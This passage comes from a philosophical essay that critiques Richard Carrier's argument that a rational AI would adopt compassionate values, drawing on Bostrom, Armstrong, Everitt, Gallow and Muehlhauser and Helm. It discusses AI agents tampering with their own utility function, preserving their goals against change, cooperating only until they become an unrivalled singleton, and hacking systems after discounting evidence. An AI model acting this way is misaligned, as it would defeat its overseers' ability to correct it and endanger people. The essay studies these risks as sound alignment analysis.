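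The selves can also disagree in the opposite way, with each preferring to be the other. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life if he took it up. They compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and find that each either tends to reward undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They suspect there may be no definitive notion of what is best when preferences change.

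Carrier's test gives the machine some reason to prefer having achievable desires to having none, but it helps much less in choosing between desires. Two selves who love different things may both want to stay as they are. Carrier says there is no objective difference between the options in such cases. That is harmless when the choice is between human and jellyfish standards of beauty, but it matters more when one self loves other people and the other loves dominating them.

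One commenter asked why the machine wouldn't make itself a harem of slaves, since it's nice when everyone serves you. Carrier replied that a machine with no desires would care no more about niceness or servants than about "a teapot orbiting Jupiter". That's true, but it would start out equally uninterested in friends. If it should want friends because it would enjoy them after changing its desires, it should want slaves for the same reason, unless owning them would make its life worse in some other way.

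### The tuna example

Another commenter tried to put the argument into numbers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that tuna exists, and an AI can choose whether to value tuna. If it values tuna, it scores +1 when it gets some and -1 when there isn't any. If it doesn't value tuna, it scores 0 either way.

| The AI's choice | Tuna exists | No tuna | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value tuna | +1 | -1 | 0 |
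| Don't value tuna | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Find out first, then value tuna only if it exists | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |

Choosing blindly gives an expected score of 0, and finding out first gives +0.5. The commenter concluded that any agent that can value things should want to know whether a thing is worth valuing.

Carrier said this seemed "too confusingly stated to vet", and suggested something simpler: once you care whether you're missing out on something, and you discover that you are, you should choose the world in which you don't.

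The commenter's arithmetic is correct. If the AI's desires were fixed, this would be an ordinary case of getting information before placing a bet. But its desires change from row to row, so the table compares a tuna lover's score with the score of an AI that doesn't care about tuna. Such scores normally represent only which outcomes an agent prefers, so adding the same number to all of an agent's scores doesn't change its preferences. If we give the indifferent AI a 2 in both worlds instead of a 0, it still doesn't care whether there is any tuna, but indifference becomes the best choice in both worlds and finding out about the tuna is worth nothing.

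To avoid this, you would need a common scale, such as how satisfied each version of the AI feels. Comparing lives with different desires isn't absurd. Parents do it when they encourage children to like music because they expect it to make the children's lives better. But the AI would also have to want a high score on that scale. Carrier's simpler version has the same problem, because an AI that doesn't want tuna isn't missing out by its own standards.

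Carrier tries to fill the gap by pointing out that answering the first question is itself a kind of satisfaction. The machine can therefore already get one satisfaction, and he thinks it can see that more would be better. But wanting to know one thing is different from wanting to have as many satisfied desires as possible. For example, someone can want to find out how a novel ends without wanting to acquire a taste for opera.

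### Is a world with more valuing in it worth more?

In the essay, Carrier also says he thinks a universe in which somebody values something is objectively worth more than one in which nobody does. Lance Bush, who introduced himself in the comments as a graduate student in social psychology and a moral antirealist, asked whom it was worth more to. He thinks something can only be valuable to someone, just as it can only be taller than something else. He imagined a universe in which trillions of beings value staring at walls. Despite all that valuing, the universe is worth nothing to Bush, because he doesn't care about staring at walls.

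Bush also accused Carrier of switching between two senses of "objective". It is an objective fact that a machine won't answer questions unless something motivates it to. But it doesn't follow that the machine ought to have that motive whatever its goals are, which is what a believer in stance-independent values would have to show.

Carrier replied that he had never claimed that any value was stance-independent. His argument requires only the fact that somebody values something in one universe and nobody does in the other. He then restated the machine's question in Bush's terms, as whether there are stances it could take that would lead to more desirable outcomes, judged from within those stances, than taking no stance at all.

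This is a good reply to the charge about "objective", at least for the machine's choice. It also answers Bush's related complaint that asking whether anything is worth valuing is like asking whether there are square circles. If the question is whether the machine would be glad to have taken on some desire, it makes sense and the answer could be "yes".

The reply doesn't successfully defend the claim about universes. "This universe is more valuable" might only mean that someone in it values something, which gives no reason to prefer that universe. If it means that the universe is preferable, Bush is right to ask by whose standard. Carrier uses it in this second sense when he argues against antinatalism, the view that people should stop having children and let humanity die out. He says that a universe in which nobody values anything can't possibly be "more valuable" than, and thus preferable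 to, one in which someone can achieve something they value. But a person who cares above all about preventing suffering could consistently prefer the first universe.

Carrier also thinks the machine could test strange values, such as valuing people screaming at tables, by asking the inhabitants of different worlds whether they would switch once they understood the alternatives. This works if they also care about being happy. But Bush stipulated that his inhabitants never experience happiness, and if all they value is staring at walls, they will judge another world by how well they could stare at walls there.

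### Why not be content with anything?

If the machine should choose whichever future self would be most satisfied, it could seemingly become that self just by changing its desires. The commenter with the tuna example suggested that an AI free to edit its desires would give the maximum score to whatever was going to happen anyway. It would then have no more reason to act than the people of Miranda.

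Carrier answered that this sounded like having no utility function, and that a rational machine would reject it because it would miss out on a lot. He has a point, because an agent that is equally pleased with everything has no preferences and will make the same choices as an agent that wants nothing. But if a maximum score for everything is equivalent to a zero for everything, the machine can't use scores to decide which desires to have, which is also the problem with the tuna example.

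In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out mathematically when an agent would edit itself like this. In one of their examples, an AI playing chess through a text interface discovers a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens on the board. They prove that an agent that judges the future by the desires it will have then has no better option than to make this kind of change. But an agent that judges the future by its current desires, and foresees how the change would affect its behavior, won't use the command, because its future self would play worse chess.

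Neither kind of agent does what Carrier wants. If Version 0 judges each possible future by the desires it will have then, a future in which it is content with whatever happens gets a perfect score. If it judges by its current desire, it avoids this outcome, but that desire is only to find out whether anything is worth valuing. So it has no reason to take on happiness or compassion unless they would help it find out.

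A commenter called Calvin Coran raised a similar problem using the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives you whatever experiences you like. He asked why a sufficiently powerful being wouldn't just give itself the best possible feelings. Carrier asked him to imagine two future selves. F1 sits happily alone in a tube, while F2 learns about the universe and creates things with other people. F2 wouldn't want to be F1. Carrier says that if F1 understood F2's life, it would recognize that F2 has real knowledge and love, and that it would prefer F2's life if it had the motivation to. But F2 could equally recognize that it would prefer the tube if it had F1's motivations, and Carrier gives no reason why F2's motivations should decide the matter.

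Coran then described a self that lives an extremely bare life, knows all about the alternatives, feels as good as possible and is horrified by the thought of leaving that life. This self has no false beliefs, so Carrier can't object to its contentment as he did to that of the murderer who took the pill and forgot his victims. Carrier replied that the machine is looking for what is true, and has to work out what it should feel good *about*. He said one of its first conclusions would be that mere feelings have no objective value, whereas knowledge and relationships do.

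In the first part of his argument, Carrier explains that the machine wouldn't delete its curiosity because deleting a question doesn't answer it. In the second part, he assumes what Coran was asking him to show. Coran asked whether someone who already felt as good as possible would feel worse on learning what they lacked, and Carrier ended the exchange without answering.

In the essay, Carrier says a brain in a tube experiencing nothing but orgasms would soon find its life meaningless. A human brain probably would, but a machine that could edit its desires could also remove its capacity for boredom. The same problem affects *Objective Moral Facts Exist in All Possible Universes*, which says an agent able to choose its own emotions would find "more and easier paths to contentment" through compassion and honesty. The easiest path for such an agent is to choose to be content. Most people wouldn't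 get into the tube because they already want real friends and real knowledge, but Carrier's machine begins without those desires.

### Does being rational already give you a goal?

In 2021 Carrier said the makers have to supply the first desire. In the 2025 article he says a rational agent "must have at least one goal: to be rational", because otherwise it wouldn't be rational in any meaningful sense. He argues that it must then also want to know whether anything is worth preferring, since it would be irrational to ignore preferable things if they existed. This reverses the order of the 2021 cascade, in which the machine values rationality because it wants to answer that question.

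The two claims are compatible if only a mind that already wants something counts as an agent. In the comments on his post about the article, Carrier says there is no agency without desire and refers readers back to Miranda. He also says there that "even a value-less AI" would end up with the usual virtues, citing the 2021 essay. But the machine in that essay isn't value-less, because its makers gave it a desire.

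One reader objected that rationality is a method, not a goal. He wants to live a good life, and he reasons because it helps. Carrier replied that his derivation starts from "any desires at all". Whatever you want, you'll get it more reliably by being rational, so you ought to want to be rational, just as a surgeon ought to sterilize her instruments.

This is plausible, but it makes the goal of being rational depend on whatever the agent wanted first. If you only want to win at chess, you have a reason to think clearly about chess, but not obviously a reason to investigate whether anything else is worth wanting, which might take time away from your chess. The 2021 machine had a reason to investigate because its makers gave it the desire to do so.

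Carrier could define a rational agent as one that wants to be rational for its own sake. All rational agents would then share a goal. But an agent that reasoned flawlessly, and valued rationality only as a means to some other goal, would not count as rational.

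## Could AI developers rely on this argument?

Carrier means his argument to apply to machines that people might build. His 2021 essay summarizes the reasoning from two earlier blog posts about such machines, *How Not to Live in Zardoz* and *Will AI Be Our Moses?*. He says that a perfectly rational AI with the four core values would try to increase the empowerment of every sentient being. Empowerment is the range of options open to an agent, which Carrier also calls its degrees of freedom.

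Carrier's example is a person trapped in a room. All else being equal, the AI would let them out, because that gives them more options. But it wouldn't open the cell of a prisoner or a criminal suspect. He thinks everyone else would lose far more options without a working justice system than the person in the cell would gain.

This gives the AI something to count, but the total could favor locking up an innocent person if that gave enough other people more options. Carrier could answer that nobody has many real options in a society that does this. To check his answer, the AI would have to compare one person's options with another's, and the essay doesn't explain how.

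Carrier gives two reasons why the AI would care about other people's options. Helping them would give it more options itself, and it would recognize that its own satisfaction does not objectively matter more than theirs. The first reason is a good one as long as free people are useful to the AI. The second fits badly with goal theory. In his debate with McKay, Carrier asked why a slave owner should care about the slaves' desires, and the same question applies to the AI. It could agree that nobody's satisfaction objectively matters more than anyone else's and still pursue its own, which is what goal theory says it ought to do.

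Carrier also thinks it probably isn't possible to build sentient robots that like being slaves. A robot might love cooking and cleaning, but to do the work expertly it would have to value knowledge and think independently. It would then compare itself with a freer version of itself and see that the freer one was better off. Carrier expects it to negotiate for a fair balance between service and time for its own intellectual pleasures. He doesn't expect it to want unlimited freedom, because too many choices conflict.

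This comparison works if the robot already wants things that freedom would bring. A robot that wanted above all to cook for its owner might think the freer version was worse off because it cooked less. Thinking for oneself doesn't have to produce a desire for independence. A devoted nurse can think for herself about how to treat her patients without wishing she had fewer of them.

If Carrier is right about the robots, the reasoning that is supposed to make a machine compassionate would also make it bargain over its working conditions. Developers therefore couldn't rely on his argument and also expect an obedient product.

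In an interview about the risks of AI, Carrier put the chance that badly designed AI would cause involuntary human extinction "without replacement" at less than one in a hundred billion billion. In the LessWrong discussion *All existential risks are of such vastly low probability*, one reader thought such an extinction was unlikely but called the number overconfident. The argument about rational machines couldn't justify a number that small, because the chance that a philosophical argument contains a mistake is far higher, and a badly designed machine might not be rational.

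### Intelligent but not rational

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that we can't assume a very intelligent machine would be wise or kind. According to his orthogonality thesis, an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on its final goals, meaning the goals it has for their own sake. For example, an AI's only final goal could be to maximize the number of paperclips. It might be better than any human at physics and diplomacy, and it would use both to get more paperclips. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like this than one with human-like values. He allows a few exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

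This seems to contradict Carrier, but Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He illustrates this with a character invented by Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will happen on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but points out that the man could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, he says, even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine might plan superbly but lack whatever faculty it needs to understand them.

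Carrier also requires a rational agent's desires to follow from true facts without fallacy. So he and Bostrom could both be right if every machine that is rational in Carrier's sense would be compassionate, and the paperclip maker is intelligent only in Bostrom's sense. Carrier could then call the paperclip maker irrational, but that wouldn't change its behavior.

Developers mostly need to know what a machine will do, so the orthogonality thesis matters to them even if Carrier is right about perfect rationality. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, which says only that highly intelligent agents with more or less any final goal can exist. He excludes goals that are too complicated to work with and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He argues that anyone who denies this version must think there is some goal for which a human society would be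 bound to fail to design an efficient algorithm, even with huge resources and a million years to try. To rule out moral objections to the project, he imagines a truthful, powerful being that will destroy everyone if the society fails and has promised that nobody will ever run the algorithm.

Carrier can accept that such an algorithm is possible, since it could pursue a goal efficiently without ever questioning it. Neither Armstrong's argument nor Bostrom's shows that bad goals are likely. Developers will aim for particular goals, and they may succeed. Armstrong says the thesis is mainly a warning to developers that high intelligence won't guarantee good goals, so they have to work carefully to instill the goals they want.

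A machine could also do harm by reasoning badly about the facts. Suppose developers test an AI's hacking skills and tell it that everything it can reach is simulated, but have accidentally connected it to the internet. The AI might see signs that the computers it is attacking are real, discount them and carry on. Discounting evidence is a failure of rationality in Carrier's sense, so this case wouldn't count against his claim about perfectly rational machines. But the AI could be skilled enough to break into a computer system and still reason badly about whether to do it.

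### A machine that already wants something else

Carrier's machine starts out wanting to know whether anything is worth valuing, but its makers could give it a desire for paperclips instead. Carrier says almost any desire gives an agent reason to value knowledge and rationality, and Bostrom agrees up to a point. He expects many kinds of agent to want to become smarter and better informed, but only in ways that help them get what they want. In formal models, the value of a piece of information is how much better you can expect to do with it than without it, so information that could never change your decisions is worth nothing.

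The paperclip maker would therefore want to know a lot about steel. It would have much less use for the discovery that friendship is more satisfying than paperclips, because it doesn't care about satisfaction. It would be even worse off if this discovery changed its goals. Suppose it will make a million paperclips next year if it keeps its goal, and none if it comes to prefer friendship. Judged by the number of paperclips, its only standard, the change would be a disaster. The chess-playing AI described by Everitt and colleagues left its utility function alone for the same reason.

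Bostrom therefore expects agents to protect their final goals in many situations, but he lists exceptions. An agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it enough to make deals. This exception helps Carrier, since even a paperclip maker could become honest if it needed partners. Another exception is an agent with a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. Carrier's machine is a bit like this, but only because its makers gave it a desire that leads it to choose other desires.

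How strong is the general tendency to keep one's desires? The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, investigated this by imagining an agent called Sia whose desires someone has picked at random. In one of his examples, Sia can keep her desires and then choose between two outcomes, *a* and *b*. Or she can change her desires, in which case she will certainly choose *a*. She may also care about whether her desires change, so there are three results to compare:

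- She keeps her desires and gets *a*.
- She keeps her desires and gets *b*.
- She changes her desires and gets *a*.

Sia will change her desires only if she likes the last result best. If each of the three results is equally likely to be her favorite, the chance that she will keep her desires is two in three. Gallow himself concludes that this chance is more than half, and he expects the same mechanism to work in many other decisions.

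It doesn't work in all of them. Gallow also describes a Sia who wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it makes her want to press the right button instead, and pressing that one changes her back. She has no reason to protect her goal, because the best way to achieve it is to keep changing it. Gallow warns that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

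Gallow's result is modest, and it concerns random desires, whereas developers train machines for particular tasks. Gallow raises this doubt himself. Carrier needs machines with all sorts of goals to be willing to reconsider them. That requires more than the lack of a strong tendency to keep their goals, and nothing in Gallow's analysis suggests that they would be willing.

Another of Gallow's findings is closer to Carrier's idea of empowerment. Suppose that each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. She will take the first prize only if she prefers it to everything she could get by waiting, so she'll probably wait. Gallow finds that, other things being equal, an agent with random desires is more likely to make choices that leave it more choices later. This gives Carrier some support for thinking that agents will often want to keep their own options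 open, but it doesn't give them a reason to increase anyone else's options. Gallow also distinguishes this tendency from a desire for power or survival. For example, it could lead Sia to play Russian roulette if each round she survived brought her another choice.

In the comments on his essay, Carrier came close to conceding that what a machine ends up valuing depends on its makers giving it the right desire at the start. He considered a machine programmed to find the worst possible state, with the least empowerment and the fewest goods, and agreed that it would end up there. He called such a machine "hobbled", because it never found out whether there was a better state, and said nobody should take its advice. The paperclip maker is hobbled in much the same way. Developers could agree that its advice about values would be worthless and still worry about what it would do.

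### When people can't fight back

A machine with the wrong goal might still cooperate with people because cooperation serves that goal. But Carrier's game-theory case for cooperation works only if people can notice when the machine cheats and punish it enough to deter cheating. In an extreme case Bostrom considers, they can't, because the machine is a "singleton", a superintelligent agent without serious rivals that can decide global policy alone. A machine whose only goal is to calculate more digits of pi may treat people well while they are useful or dangerous to it. But if it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating, Bostrom says, its behavior "would instantly take a sinister turn". Armstrong agrees that an AI skilled at cooperation would stop cooperating once doing so no longer served its purpose.

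The machine's goal would be the same throughout. Developers who had watched it cooperate for years would have learned that cooperation had served that goal so far, but not what the machine would do once it no longer needed anyone.

Carrier could reply that even a very powerful machine might not be sure it had no rivals. Bostrom allows that other superintelligences might exist somewhere, or that the machine might be in a computer simulation run by one, and he says we don't fully understand how such possibilities would affect its plans. A cautious machine might treat people well in case something stronger was watching. But it would have to guess what the watcher wanted, and it might guess something other than kindness.

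Carrier told the commenter who asked about slaves that his machine would have no desire for them. That answer doesn't help with a machine that already wants something and has the power to take it.

In the essay, Carrier says that people are immoral only because they are too stupid, irrational or ignorant to see that immorality defeats their own purposes. He bases this partly on how the rest of society will respond to immorality. A singleton could be intelligent, rational and well informed, and have little to fear from society.

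### Building on human wants instead

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, also wanted to base a machine's values on informed desires, but human ones. They argue that a machine could be extremely good at achieving its goals and still not be open to moral argument. Developers should therefore get its goals right before it becomes too powerful to control.

This is difficult, partly because people don't know very well what they want. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The researchers then sometimes secretly swapped the photographs and asked the men to explain their choice. Few of the men noticed the swap, and the rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected.

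Simple instructions could also go badly wrong. If developers told a powerful machine to satisfy human desires as fully as possible, it might rewire everyone to want only to lie quietly on the ground, because that could be easier than satisfying the desires people already have. Carrier's machine has a version of this problem when it seeks its own satisfaction, since it can edit its desires until it is content with anything.

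Muehlhauser and Helm recommend looking at what people would want if they knew more and had more of the desires they would like to have. For example, Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't, and a sociopath called Anthony reads about altruism and wishes he wanted to help people. The best-known proposal of this kind is AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which he describes as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were improved in several other ways.

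Goal theory closely resembles these proposals, because it also appeals to what an agent would want under better conditions. Carrier trusts the machine's informed wants to turn out well for people, whereas Muehlhauser and Helm would have developers start from people's own informed wants. Their approach is safer, because if a fully informed paperclip maker still wanted paperclips, its informed wants would be of no use to developers.

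Goal theory itself seems to recommend the same thing. What developers ought to do depends on what *they* would want if they were informed and rational. Presumably they would want their children to survive, whether or not this satisfied the machine. Carrier might add that compassionate developers would also care about the machine's satisfaction if it was sentient. That would be a reason to build a machine that enjoys living with people, but they would still have to work out how.

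Muehlhauser and Helm leave open how to carry out their proposal. They ask whose values developers should use, which procedure they should follow to idealize those values, whether a computer could run that procedure without doing unacceptable harm, and how far people's values would converge. Carrier also faces the question of convergence, but disagreement causes him less trouble because his theory allows different moral facts for different people. Developers building a single powerful machine would have to decide what to do about people whose informed wants conflict.

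Another of their questions is whether the machine would keep its values while it improved itself. The tendency to preserve one's goals could help, because a machine that cared about people would have a reason to keep caring about them. But it would also have a reason to preserve any mistakes in the values its developers gave it, so giving it a fixed list of present-day values is risky. Muehlhauser and Helm favor idealized values partly because those values leave room for moral progress.
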